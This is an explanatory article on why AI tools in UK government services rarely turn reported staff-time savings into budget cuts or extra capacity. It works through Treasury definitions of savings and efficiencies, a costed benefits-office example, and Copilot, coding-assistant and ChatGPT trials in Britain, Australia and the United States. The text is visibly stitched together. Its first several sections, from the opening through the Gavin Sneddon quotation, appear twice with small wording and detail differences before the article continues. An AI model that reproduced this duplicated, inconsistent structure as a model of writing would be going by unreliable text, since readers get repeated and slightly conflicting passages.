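# Why AI gains in government services rarely become cost savings or capacity

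## What counts as a gain from AI in a government service?

Government departments, councils and public agencies now use artificial intelligence for much of their desk work, including drafting letters, writing up meetings, sorting incoming post, answering questions from the public and identifying claims that look fraudulent. Ministers and officials expect these tools to save staff time, and they expect the saved time to lower spending or provide more service for the same money. The second expectation is doubtful. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, says that promises of large financial savings from higher productivity are "not yet borne out by real world experience", in government or in business. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports a warning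 from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, that such promises already shape policy and spending.

Some of the disagreement is about what "saving" means. One official uses it to mean minutes of staff time, another to mean fewer posts, and a finance director to mean a smaller budget. An AI tool can save staff time without reducing the number of posts or the budget.

### The tools

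A hypothetical benefits office with 1,000 staff that decides disability benefit claims might use several kinds of AI. Office assistants draft emails and summarise long documents. According to the National Audit Office, the main one in UK central government is Microsoft's Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs. Transcription tools write notes of interviews with claimants. Document tools copy details from application forms into the case system, or triage the post so that staff see urgent letters first. A chatbot on the website answers claimants' questions, and a fraud detector flags unusual claims for investigators.

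These tools produce different kinds of gains. Assistants, transcription and document triage shorten tasks that staff already do. A chatbot helps the office mainly by reducing phone calls. Fraud detection can save public money without reducing staff work, because it prevents or recovers fraudulent benefit payments. Most of the argument about AI and public budgets concerns the tools that shorten tasks, and so does the arithmetic below.

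### From a minute to a decision

Suppose a caseworker needs 60 minutes to read a claimant's file and write the decision, but 45 minutes with an AI summary of the medical letters. The *time saving* is the difference between how long the task takes with AI and how long it would have taken without it, in this case 15 minutes. The time without AI is a *counterfactual* because nobody can observe it once the caseworker has used the tool. Evaluators usually estimate it from a comparison group of staff who lack the tool. If the caseworker estimates it from memory instead, the result is a *self-reported saving*.

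*Capacity* is the number of claims the office can decide in a period at a given quality. Cutting fifteen minutes from the writing raises capacity only if writing is what holds claims up. If every claim waits six weeks for a medical assessment, the assessment is the *bottleneck*, the step that sets the pace of the whole process, and faster writing won't increase the number of claims decided.

*Output* is what the office produces, which here means decisions on claims. It can stay flat while capacity grows, for instance if no more people apply. *Productivity* is output, adjusted for quality where possible, divided by inputs, which in an office like this are mostly staff hours. An *outcome* is what the service changes for people, such as disabled people receiving the right amount of money in time to pay the rent. If an office decides more claims but gets more of them wrong, its output has risen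 but its outcomes may have worsened.

A *cashable saving* lets the office spend less on posts, overtime or contracts. A *non-cashable benefit* has value but leaves spending unchanged, as when the caseworker uses the 15 minutes to ring a claimant about a missing bank statement. British official documents call these "cash-releasing" and "non-cash-releasing" benefits. The College of Policing's *Appendix* (2026), which lists benefit types for police forces, classes time savings as non-cash-releasing and efficiencies that reduce labour costs as cash-releasing, so a freed hour is non-cashable until the office uses it to cut spending.

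### Efficiency and saving in the Treasury's sense

*The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), from the UK's finance ministry, HM Treasury, defines an efficiency more strictly than most people do. It means spending less for the same or greater output, or getting more output for the same spending. Higher productivity alone is not enough. If a benefits office loses a third of its caseworkers and decides a quarter fewer claims, each remaining caseworker decides an eighth more than before. Productivity has risen, but the change doesn't count as an efficiency because total output has fallen.

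HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) counts savings (£7.2bn that year) separately from efficiencies (£9.2bn). A saving in this sense is a cut in planned spending that comes from something other than greater efficiency, such as lower demand, a change of policy or a decision not to go ahead with planned spending. It is a saving if an office spends less because fewer people claim a benefit, or if a minister cancels the office's AI project and keeps the money. But the Treasury also uses the term "cash releasing efficiency savings" for efficiencies that let spending fall. Those are the cashable savings that people usually have in mind when they hear that AI will save the taxpayer money.

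In an example from the framework, ten staff handle 100 customer queries an hour, and a new IT system raises this to 150. HM Treasury classes the gain as non-cash-releasing because the budget has not changed. But the same system could have released cash. At the new speed, seven people would more than cover the original 100 queries, and the department could have stopped paying for the other three posts. The Treasury calls the distinction "one of choice" because the budget holder can either cut the budget or accept more output for the same money.

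Anyone who claims a cash-releasing saving must show that it has already happened, is net of what it cost to achieve, and will recur in later years. They must also show that it does not push costs onto another department or a council, or worsen performance. At the last stage of the ministry's reporting scale, the department's actual spending reflects the saving. A staff survey about minutes saved cannot establish most of this.

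### The conversion, worked through

Time leaks away at several points between a reported minute and a lower budget. One line of arithmetic holds the main ones:

> net cash saving = (hours reported saved × share that is real × share usable in blocks × share that reduces paid hours × hourly cost) − cost of the tool, training and checking

Each share applies to what remains after the one before it. The first allows for error in the reports, since people are guessing how long a task would otherwise have taken. The second is needed because the 26 minutes a day are usually spread across tasks, such as four minutes on an email and six on meeting notes. The National Audit Office observes that a few minutes on each of many tasks rarely add up to a useful stretch of working time. The third depends on whether managers leave a vacancy unfilled, cut overtime or end a contract. If they do none of these,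 the wage bill stays the same.

Somebody has to check the AI's summary against the medical letters. In Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute say they found significant differences in how long staff spent checking AI transcripts. If staff already allowed for checking when they estimated the minutes saved, that time should not be subtracted again.

The benefits office example uses a British government trial of Copilot, for which the government reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day per user. The three shares are invented. With 1,000 staff, 220 working days and £25 an hour, the reported saving comes to about 95,300 hours, worth £2.4m. On a 7.4-hour working day, that equals the working hours of 59 full-time employees, or 59 full-time equivalents (FTEs).

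If half of the reported time savings are real, they amount to 47,700 hours. If a third of those hours are usable, 15,900 remain. If managers then cut paid hours by half of that amount, the reduction is 7,900 hours, equivalent to about five posts or £199,000.

The office also has to pay for licences. Microsoft currently lists Copilot for large organisations at £23.10 per user per month, paid yearly and before VAT, or £277.20 a year. Verdict, a technology news site, quoted the same annual price in its commentary on the trial. A thousand licences cost £277,200, which leaves the office £79,000 worse off before it has trained anybody. Verdict thought the government could probably get a discount of about 20%, but the office would still be about £23,000 short. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organisation* explains that the more advanced features, where the user hands a piece of work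 over to the AI, carry an additional charge based on use, so the total bill may be higher.

The example's rate of £25 an hour covers salary alone. The mean civil service salary in 2025 was £40,700, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser (2025)* (2025), which is about £25 an hour over 220 days of 7.4 hours. The employer also pays pension contributions and national insurance, and saves these too when it cuts a post. The example was not meant as a forecast, and its negative result is not robust, because it would break even on the licences at about £35 an hour.

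What the formula does show is how strongly the answer depends on shares that hardly anyone measures. These are the results for kinder assumptions, still at £25 an hour and the list price, with nothing deducted for training or checking:

| Share that is real | Share usable in blocks | Share that reduces paid hours | Cash released | After licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | £199,000 | −£79,000 |
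| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | £447,000 | +£170,000 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | £1,005,000 | +£728,000 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | £0 | −£277,000 |

With three-quarters at every step, which seems generous, the office keeps a sizeable surplus, but still less than a third of the £2.4m headline figure. In the last row, the tool works just as well and staff use the time just as well, but the office cuts no paid hours, so it loses the full price of the licences.

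To break even, the three shares multiplied together need to reach about 12%, and the first example reaches 8%. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising spending proposals, calls this kind of threshold a *switching value*, meaning the value of an assumption at which a proposal stops being worth the money. If half the time saved is real and a third of that is usable, managers would have to turn 70% of the usable hours into a reduction in paid hours to cover the cost of the licences.

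The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared Copilot users with colleagues who had no licence and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. If that estimate replaces the invented figure of 26 minutes discounted by half, and the other two shares stay the same, the office comes out £13,000 ahead, which is close to breaking even. The estimate relies on what staff reported, so it may still be too high.

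People argue most about the third share. Verdict quotes Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData: "Time saved is added value. It is not a saving." In his view, it becomes a saving only if a restructuring makes people redundant. I think the staffing figures suggest this goes too far, because people also leave without being made redundant.

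## What counts as a gain from AI in a government service?

Government departments, councils and public agencies now use artificial intelligence for much of their desk work, including drafting letters, writing up meetings, sorting incoming post, answering questions from the public and picking out claims that look fraudulent. Ministers and officials expect these tools to save staff time, and they expect that time to turn into money, or into more service for the same money. The second expectation is doubtful. *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, says that promises of large financial savings from higher productivity are "not yet borne out by real world experience", in government or in business. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports a warning from the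 Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, that such promises already influence policy and spending.

Some of the disagreement is about what "saving" means. An official may use it to mean time saved, while a finance director means a smaller budget, and an AI tool can save time without reducing the budget.

### The tools

A hypothetical benefits office with 1,000 staff, which decides claims for a disability benefit, might use several kinds of AI. Office assistants draft emails and summarise long documents. According to the National Audit Office, the main one in UK central government is Microsoft's Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs. Transcription tools produce notes of interviews with claimants. Document tools copy details from application forms into the case system, or sort the post so that staff see urgent letters first. A chatbot on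 the website answers claimants' questions, and a fraud detector flags unusual claims for an investigator.

These tools produce different kinds of gains. Assistants, transcription and document triage shorten tasks that staff already do. A chatbot helps the office mainly by reducing the number of phone calls. Fraud detection can save public money without saving staff time, by preventing or recovering fraudulent benefit payments. Most of the debate about AI and public budgets concerns the tools that shorten tasks, and so does the arithmetic below.

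### From a minute to a decision

Suppose a caseworker needs 60 minutes to read a claimant's file and write the decision, or 45 minutes with an AI summary of the medical letters. The *time saving* is 15 minutes, the difference between how long the task takes with AI and how long it would have taken without it. The time without AI is a *counterfactual*. Nobody observes it when the caseworker uses AI, so evaluators usually estimate it from a comparison group of staff who lack the tool. If the caseworker estimates it from memory instead, the result is a *self-reported saving*.

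*Capacity* is the number of claims the office can decide in a period at a given quality. Saving fifteen minutes on the writing raises capacity only if the writing is what delays claims. If every claim waits six weeks for a medical assessment, the assessment is the *bottleneck*, the step that sets the pace of the whole process, and faster writing won't let the office decide more claims.

*Output* is what the office produces, in this case decisions. It can stay flat while capacity grows, for instance if no more people apply. *Productivity* is output, adjusted for quality where possible, divided by inputs, which in an office like this one are mostly staff hours. An *outcome* is the effect on people, such as disabled people receiving the right amount of money in time to pay the rent. An office that decides more claims but gets more of them wrong has raised its output and may have worsened its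 outcomes.

A *cashable saving* lets the office spend less on posts, overtime or contracts. A *non-cashable benefit* has value but leaves spending where it was, as when the caseworker uses the 15 minutes to ring a claimant about a missing bank statement. A freed hour is non-cashable until someone uses it to cut spending. British official documents call the two types "cash-releasing" and "non-cash-releasing". The College of Policing's *Appendix* (2026), which lists benefit types for police forces, classes time savings as non-cash-releasing and efficiencies that reduce labour costs as cash-releasing.

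### Efficiency and saving in the Treasury's sense

HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, uses "efficiency" and "productivity" more strictly than most people do. *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) defines an efficiency as spending less for the same or greater output, or getting more output for the same spending. Higher productivity alone is not enough. If the benefits office loses a third of its caseworkers and decides a quarter fewer claims, each remaining caseworker decides an eighth more than before. Productivity has risen, but the change does not count as an efficiency because output has fallen.

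When HM Treasury distinguishes savings from efficiencies, a saving is a cut in planned spending that doesn't come from greater efficiency. Its *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) gives lower demand, changes of policy and decisions not to go ahead with planned spending as examples. Departments reported £7.2bn of such savings that year, separate from £9.2bn of efficiencies. If an office spends less because fewer people claim a benefit, that is a saving. It is also a saving if a minister cancels the office's AI project and keeps the money. Confusingly, the Treasury also uses "cash releasing efficiency savings" for efficiencies that let spending fall. Those are the cashable savings that people usually have in mind when they hear that AI will save the taxpayer money.

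In one of the framework's examples, ten staff handle 100 customer queries an hour, and a new IT system raises this to 150. HM Treasury classes the gain as non-cash-releasing because the budget has not changed. But the same system could have released cash. At the new speed, seven people would more than cover the original 100 queries, and the department could have stopped paying for the other three posts. The Treasury calls the distinction "one of choice". The budget holder either cuts the budget or accepts more output for the same money.

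Anyone who claims a cash-releasing saving must show that it is net of what it cost to achieve, recurs in later years, does not push costs onto another department or a council, and does not harm performance. The saving must also have already happened, and at the last stage of the ministry's reporting scale it is reflected in the department's actual spending. A staff survey about minutes saved cannot establish most of this.

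### The conversion, worked through

Time leaks away at several points between a reported minute and a lower budget. One line of arithmetic holds the main ones:

> net cash saving = (hours reported saved × share that is real × share usable in blocks × share that reduces paid hours × hourly cost) − cost of the tool, training and checking

Each share applies to what remains after the previous one. The share that is real allows for error in the reports, since people are guessing how long a task would otherwise have taken. The share usable in blocks is needed because the 26 minutes saved each day are usually scattered across tasks, such as four minutes on an email and six on meeting notes. The National Audit Office observes that a few minutes saved on each of many tasks rarely add up to a useful stretch of working time. The share that reduces paid hours depends on whether managers leave a vacancy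 unfilled, cut overtime or end a contract. If they do none of these, the wage bill stays the same.

Somebody has to check the AI's summary against the medical letters. In Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute report significant differences in how long staff spent checking AI transcripts. If staff already allowed for checking when they estimated the minutes saved, that time should not be subtracted again.

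The UK government reported that users in its Copilot trial saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The three shares are invented. If the benefits office has 1,000 staff who each work 220 days a year at £25 an hour, the reported saving comes to about 95,300 hours a year, worth £2.4m. With a 7.4-hour working day, that is 59 full-time equivalents (one FTE is the hours one full-time employee works).

If half of the reported time saving is real, that leaves 47,700 hours. If a third of those hours are usable, 15,900 remain. If managers then cut paid hours by half of that amount, the government saves 7,900 paid hours, which is about five posts, or £199,000.

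The cost of licences has to be set against that. Microsoft currently lists Copilot for large organisations at £23.10 per user per month, paid yearly and before VAT, or £277.20 a year. Verdict, a technology news site, quoted the same price in its commentary on the trial. A thousand licences cost £277,200, which leaves the office £79,000 worse off before any training. Half a day's training for each user would take another 3,700 hours out of the first year. Verdict thought the government could probably get a discount of about 20%, but that would still leave the office some £23,000 short. The total may be higher, because the more advanced features, where the user hands a piece of work over to the AI, carry an extra charge based on use, as Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organisation* explains.

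The £25 hourly rate in the example covers salary alone. The mean civil service salary in 2025 was £40,700, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser (2025)*, which works out at almost exactly £25 an hour over 220 days of 7.4 hours. The employer also pays pension contributions and national insurance, and saves those costs too when a post is removed. At about £35 an hour the example would break even on the licences, so the loss is sensitive to the hourly rate used.

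The sturdier point is how strongly the answer depends on shares that hardly anyone measures. These are the results for kinder assumptions, still at £25 an hour and the list price, with nothing deducted for training or checking:

| Share that is real | Share usable in blocks | Share that reduces paid hours | Cash released | After licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | £199,000 | −£79,000 |
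| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | £447,000 | +£170,000 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | £1,005,000 | +£728,000 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | £0 | −£277,000 |

With three-quarters at every step, which seems generous, the office keeps a large surplus, but it is less than a third of the £2.4m headline figure. In the last row, the tool saves just as much usable time, but the office cuts no paid hours and so loses the full price of the licences.

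To break even, the three shares multiplied together need to reach only about 12%, but the opening example reaches 8%. If half the time saved is real and a third of that is usable, managers would have to cut paid hours by 70% of the usable time to cover the cost of the licences. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising spending proposals, calls this kind of threshold a *switching value*, meaning the value of an assumption at which a proposal stops being worth the money.

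The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared head-office staff who used Copilot with colleagues who had no licence, and estimated that it saved 19 minutes a day. If that figure replaces the invented saving of half of 26 minutes, and the other two shares stay the same, the office comes out £13,000 ahead, which is close to breaking even. The 19 minutes may still be an overestimate, because it relies on what staff reported.

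People argue most about whether paid hours will ever fall. They can fall without redundancies if an office leaves posts empty when people leave. Gavin Sneddon, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, disagrees. Verdict quotes him: "Time saved is added value. It is not a saving." He thinks it becomes one only if a restructuring makes people redundant. But the Cabinet Office counted 38,610 leavers from the civil service in 2025 against 549,660 people in post, or about 7%. At that rate an office of 1,000 loses some 70 people a year, and it would have to leave only five of those posts empty to save the £199,000. The leavers would have to come from the teams that have gained time, and their colleagues would have to pick up the work.

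### Gains that never reach the budget

A gain that is not cashable can still justify the tool. In the opening example, managers used half of the 15,900 usable hours to reduce paid hours. The other 7,900 stayed with the staff, and the formula values them at zero because it counts only cash. At 45 minutes a decision, they are enough to decide some 10,600 more claims a year, provided there are claims ready to decide. At £25 an hour, all 15,900 usable hours are worth £397,000, which is £120,000 more than the licences cost, even though the project loses £79,000 in cash.

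HM Treasury tells departments to judge a proposal's value for money by its social value, meaning everything that affects the wellbeing of UK residents, and not by financial returns alone. By this standard, giving a claimant a correct decision in ten weeks instead of fourteen is a gain even if the office's budget doesn't fall.

The £25 price is a weak spot in this reasoning, because an hour of freed time is worth its wage only if the office uses it for something worth that much. Users in the Department for Work and Pensions trial reported moving their time to project delivery, strategic planning and support for senior leaders. This work may well be valuable, but it is much harder to count than decided claims. HM Treasury also requires appraisers to mark expected benefits down and costs up for optimism bias, the tendency of people who propose projects to expect too much of them. That bias can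 easily inflate a benefit that nobody can count.

The office also cannot spend a non-cashable benefit. If the finance ministry has already cut the office's budget because of the £2.4m, the office will have to find money for wages elsewhere, since the 10,600 extra decisions do not free up any cash.

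## How much staff time have government trials found that AI saves?

Government trials have reported savings of about 20 minutes to an hour and a half a day per user. Nearly all of these figures are based on users' own estimates. The savings are probably real for some tasks, but their size is uncertain, and most of the known errors inflate the figures.

### Where the 26 minutes came from

The 26-minute figure in the benefits office example comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which reports on the largest British trial. The service, the UK government's central digital team, gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Towards the end of the trial it surveyed users, and 7,115 responded.

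The survey asked people to choose a band to estimate how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators gave each person the midpoint of their band, counting the top band as 60 minutes. The average was 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

Counting the top band as 60 minutes makes the average too low if some users saved two hours. But the scale had no band for users whom Copilot slowed down, so someone who lost half an hour a day to bad drafts could count as roughly zero at worst. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

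In the same survey, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. This is good evidence that people liked it, but weaker evidence that it saved them time. Only 63% thought their productivity would fall without it, so at least 19% wanted to keep Copilot without believing that losing it would make them less productive. Some valued it for other reasons. Users with dyslexia and dyspraxia said it made writing much easier, a benefit that measuring time saved would largely leave out.

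A bigger problem is that almost two-thirds of the cohort did not answer the survey. In the notes to its press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, the UK government says it averaged the reported savings "across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals". It put the total at the equivalent of 1,130 people's working years. Microsoft's usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used Copilot in the previous 30 days, while only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used it at all. The two measures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that many people who didn't use Copilot also didn't answer the survey. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average would drop from 26 minutes to about nine. That is too pessimistic, since many of them did use Copilot, but it shows how much the figure depends on people who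 didn't answer.

The Government Digital Service was fairly open about this, labelling the savings as self-reported and advising readers to consult other research on how reliable such figures are. Ministers were less cautious. In a statement to MPs, the technology department called the methodology "robust" and wrote of "people saving an average of 26 minutes per day", without mentioning that those people had estimated the savings themselves (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025).

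### The coding trial

The same digital team also tested AI coding assistants, which suggest, write and check computer code. The trial ran from November 2024 to February 2025 (ITPro, *UK government programmers trialed AI coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub, and Google*, 2025). The team distributed 1,900 licences across more than 50 public bodies (Government Digital Service, *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector*, 2025), and staff redeemed about 1,270 of them (based on figures in the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*).

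Users in a cross-government AI trial reported saving 56 minutes a day, which over a working year adds up to the 28 days in the government's headline. The largest part, 24 minutes, came from writing code and analysis. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) lists the evaluators' reservations. They surveyed users at the start, middle and end but did not track individuals between surveys, so they struggled to measure change. They also warned that savings on different tasks might overlap. A developer who spends ten minutes less looking for an example might report those minutes under both "searching" and "writing code", and the total would count them twice.

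Developers used only 15% of the generated code without editing it. The government cited this as proof that they were checking the output carefully, which may well be true. But editing also takes time, and developers may remember how quickly the code appeared but forget how long they spent fixing it.

As in the Copilot trial, there was a 19-point gap between the share of respondents who preferred not to go back to working without the tools (58%) and the share who thought their productivity would fall if they lost them (39%). The Government Digital Service told public bodies that this trial's evidence would be "the backbone" of their future business cases, but the evidence seems too weak for that, at least where a business case needs an estimate of hours saved.

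### A stricter count at the Department for Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade was one of the 12 organisations in the Copilot trial, and its analysts ran their own evaluation alongside it, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It is the most informative of the British self-report studies because the analysts tried to count the time Copilot wasted as well as the time it saved.

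The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the other 30% to staff whom the analysts picked at random. For one week in November 2024, the analysts asked licence holders to keep a diary of every task they did with Copilot. For each task, people recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. The analysts received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, covering 1,424 uses of Copilot.

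The raw saving was the estimated time without Copilot minus the time with it. The analysts corrected this figure by counting all the time spent as a loss if the user threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was there. Suppose an official spends half an hour making an image for a slide with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. The raw saving is an hour and a half, but if the slide would have had no image without Copilot, the corrected saving is minus half an hour.

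These are some of the results, in average hours saved per task:

| Task | Logged uses | As reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 234 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 82 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0 |
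| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

The correction barely changes the time saved on drafting and email, which people do anyway, but it removes the saving on presentations. Multiplying each task's average saving by its number of uses gives a rough total of 1,400 hours saved before the correction and 600 after it. The saving per diary keeper falls from about 56 minutes a working day to about 24. The Government Digital Service's survey had no such correction.

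The rule arguably undervalues new tasks, because it gives no value to an image that nobody would otherwise have made, even though that image may improve a presentation. But the corrected column shows how much time the tool freed much more accurately than the raw one.

Microsoft's logs show that licence holders took an average of 72 Copilot actions each over the pilot's 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. The analysts warn against comparing their results with other departments' because the methods differ, but the average licence holder here could have saved 26 minutes a day only if each action saved about 23 minutes on average. Users estimated that Copilot saved them only about 12 minutes on an email. The diary keepers were probably heavier users than the people who never returned a diary.

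The analysts also gave short fictional tasks to six staff with Copilot and five without. They timed the work from recordings, and a colleague marked the results without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (of 5) | Accuracy without (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
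| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

Copilot users summarised reports much faster and better. They were slower and less accurate in Excel, although the diaries had recorded a time saving for data analysis. They finished the PowerPoint task almost eight minutes sooner, but their slides were much worse, and someone would presumably have had to redo them.

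These timings are a better kind of evidence than memory, but there are far too few of them. Each person did only two of the four tasks, so the 41 minutes for summarising without Copilot is the average of two people. One slow reader could account for most of the gap. The department concluded that the observed tasks broadly matched the diaries, so bias in the diaries was small. Eleven people are too few to support that conclusion, particularly when two of the four tasks contradicted the diaries.

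### What "did not find evidence" means

The evaluation became known for one sentence, in which the Department for Business and Trade said it "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". Markson shortened this to "no evidence of productivity benefits", which is accurate but easy to misread as a finding that Copilot did nothing for productivity. The analysts wrote that productivity was not a key aim of the study and that they had collected limited data on it.

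To detect a change in productivity, the evaluators would have needed a count of what staff produced, such as briefings or answered letters, and the same count from before the pilot or from similar staff without licences. They had neither. Their evidence came from interviews with 13 users, many of whom felt they were saving time, and from six colleagues without licences, who had not noticed any improvement in the users' work. Those colleagues would be unlikely to notice if a user finished a briefing 20 minutes early.

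Even a study that counted output properly would have needed many more people. Saving 26 minutes of a 7.4-hour day could raise output by about 6% if staff put all of that time into the same work. Suppose output varies between similar staff by about 30% of the average (an invented but plausible figure for office work). The standard formula then gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/6)², or about 390 people in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a 6% difference. A study with six people in one group and five in the other would almost certainly miss it.

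The sentence leaves open whether the pilot raised productivity. It still counts against citing the pilot as proof that it did, because the department reviewed its own mostly favourable results and declined to draw that conclusion.

### Trials in Australia and the United States

Other governments have used similar methods and reported larger savings. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency coordinated a Copilot trial from January to June 2024. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) reports that 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies took part, while iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reports 5,765 licences. Agencies nominated participants rather than selecting them at random, and participants reported saving an average of an hour a day.

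iTnews reports that two-thirds of participants used Copilot "a few times a week" or less, so the hour a day cannot be an average over everyone's working days unless they saved several hours each time they opened it. A Microsoft manager quoted by FST Media was more careful, claiming savings of "up to an hour a day" across summarising, drafting and searching for information. The sample was also limited. According to The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results*, a little over 2,000 people gave feedback, and some questions received only a few hundred answers.

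Australia's Treasury evaluated its own part of the trial and calculated that Copilot would be worth buying if it saved a mid-level official at least 13 minutes a week, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. The reported savings would exceed that threshold even if heavily discounted. But the calculation assumes that the official spends the saved time on higher-value work, and it measures value, not a reduction in the Treasury's budget.

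In Pennsylvania, 175 state employees from 14 agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise for a year. They reported saving 95 minutes a day, the highest figure in any of these trials, but the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania stated when it announced the results that this applied only to days when they used the tool. By August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting "an average 95 minutes per day" without that condition. Someone who saved 95 minutes on two working days in five would average 38 minutes a day. The participants were volunteers, and 136 of them gave feedback. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) states that the participants do not represent the state's workforce.

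The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer ran a ChatGPT pilot in 2025 and surveyed staff before and after. Its report, *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), gives savings of "30–60+ minutes per day", a wide range with no upper limit.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

Users often have to guess how much time they saved at the end of a week or a whole trial, and it is easy to remember writing from scratch as slower than it was. Users also make simple mistakes. When analysts at the Department for Business and Trade checked the most extreme diary entries, they found that some people had typed minutes into a box that asked for hours.

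Using volunteers makes this bias worse, because people who ask for an AI tool tend to like AI. In the Department for Business and Trade trial, volunteers were also more likely to return a diary: roughly 35% did, compared with 18% of staff who received a licence at random. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, which is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison includes only people who replied.

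Users may also have a reason to overstate the time they save. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its Copilot users in the second half of February 2025, and their licences were due to run out at the end of March. 77% said they were extremely interested in an extension. The department warns that wanting to keep Copilot may have influenced their answers about time.

The department also had answers to that survey from 2,535 staff without licences, so it could estimate the time saved in two ways. When it asked users directly how much time they saved, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Those answers average about 37 minutes under the Government Digital Service's midpoint method. When the department compared how long users and non-users said they spent on eight routine tasks, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes.

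The 19-minute estimate also has problems. It was 10 to 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI. They suggest that AI enthusiasts may spend longer on such tasks to begin with, which would hide part of the benefit. That could be right, but they measured interest after people had used Copilot for months, and a good experience may have raised the interest people remembered having. The estimate is also close to the plain average of the eight task estimates, which run from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. If each of those were a separate daily saving, they would add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of the working day, which is hard to believe. It is therefore doubtful that 19 minutes is a daily total, and the near break-even result for the benefits office, which assumed it was, is less reliable than it looked.

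A three-month trial can overstate or understate the time AI saves because the tool is new to its users. At the Department for Business and Trade, half of licence holders used Copilot on the busiest day, 8 October, but the average for working days was 30%, so enthusiasm evidently faded for some. But people there also told interviewers that they used it more as they learned what it was good for, and in the cross-government trial the Christmas holidays and late licences left people less time to learn. A longer trial might have found that fewer people used Copilot but that each of them saved more time.

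### The Public Accounts Committee's challenge

Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, was still citing the 26-minute figure in December 2025, along with the coding trial, in a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Public Sector*). On 5 March 2026, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, wrote to the Cabinet Office's most senior official to ask how the government had calculated the "curiously specific" figure (House of Commons, 2026, *AI efficiencies*). He presumed that it was self-reported and might not represent the time people actually saved. He also asked which tasks and groups the analysis had left out.

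Part of the answer was in the trial report from nine months earlier, which describes the bands and midpoints. The precision comes from averaging thousands of rough answers, which can produce an exact-looking number even when the guesses are poor. Clifton-Brown's harder question was how the government had allowed for the costs of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security, and how saved time would turn into benefits that outweighed them. The permanent secretary of the technology department replied on 23 March, the committee's deadline, and the committee published the reply on 20 April as *Letter from Permanent Secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

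### Would better tools change the answer?

Most of these trials tested tools from 2024, and AI models have improved enormously since, so some of the results above are surely out of date. The Department for Work and Pensions accepts that its findings may not hold for newer versions of Copilot. A current model may do better with spreadsheets and slides than Copilot did for those few civil servants in early 2025. Better output would also save more time because people would discard less of it. In the diaries, discarded output alone cut the average saving on an image from 1.5 hours to 0.3.

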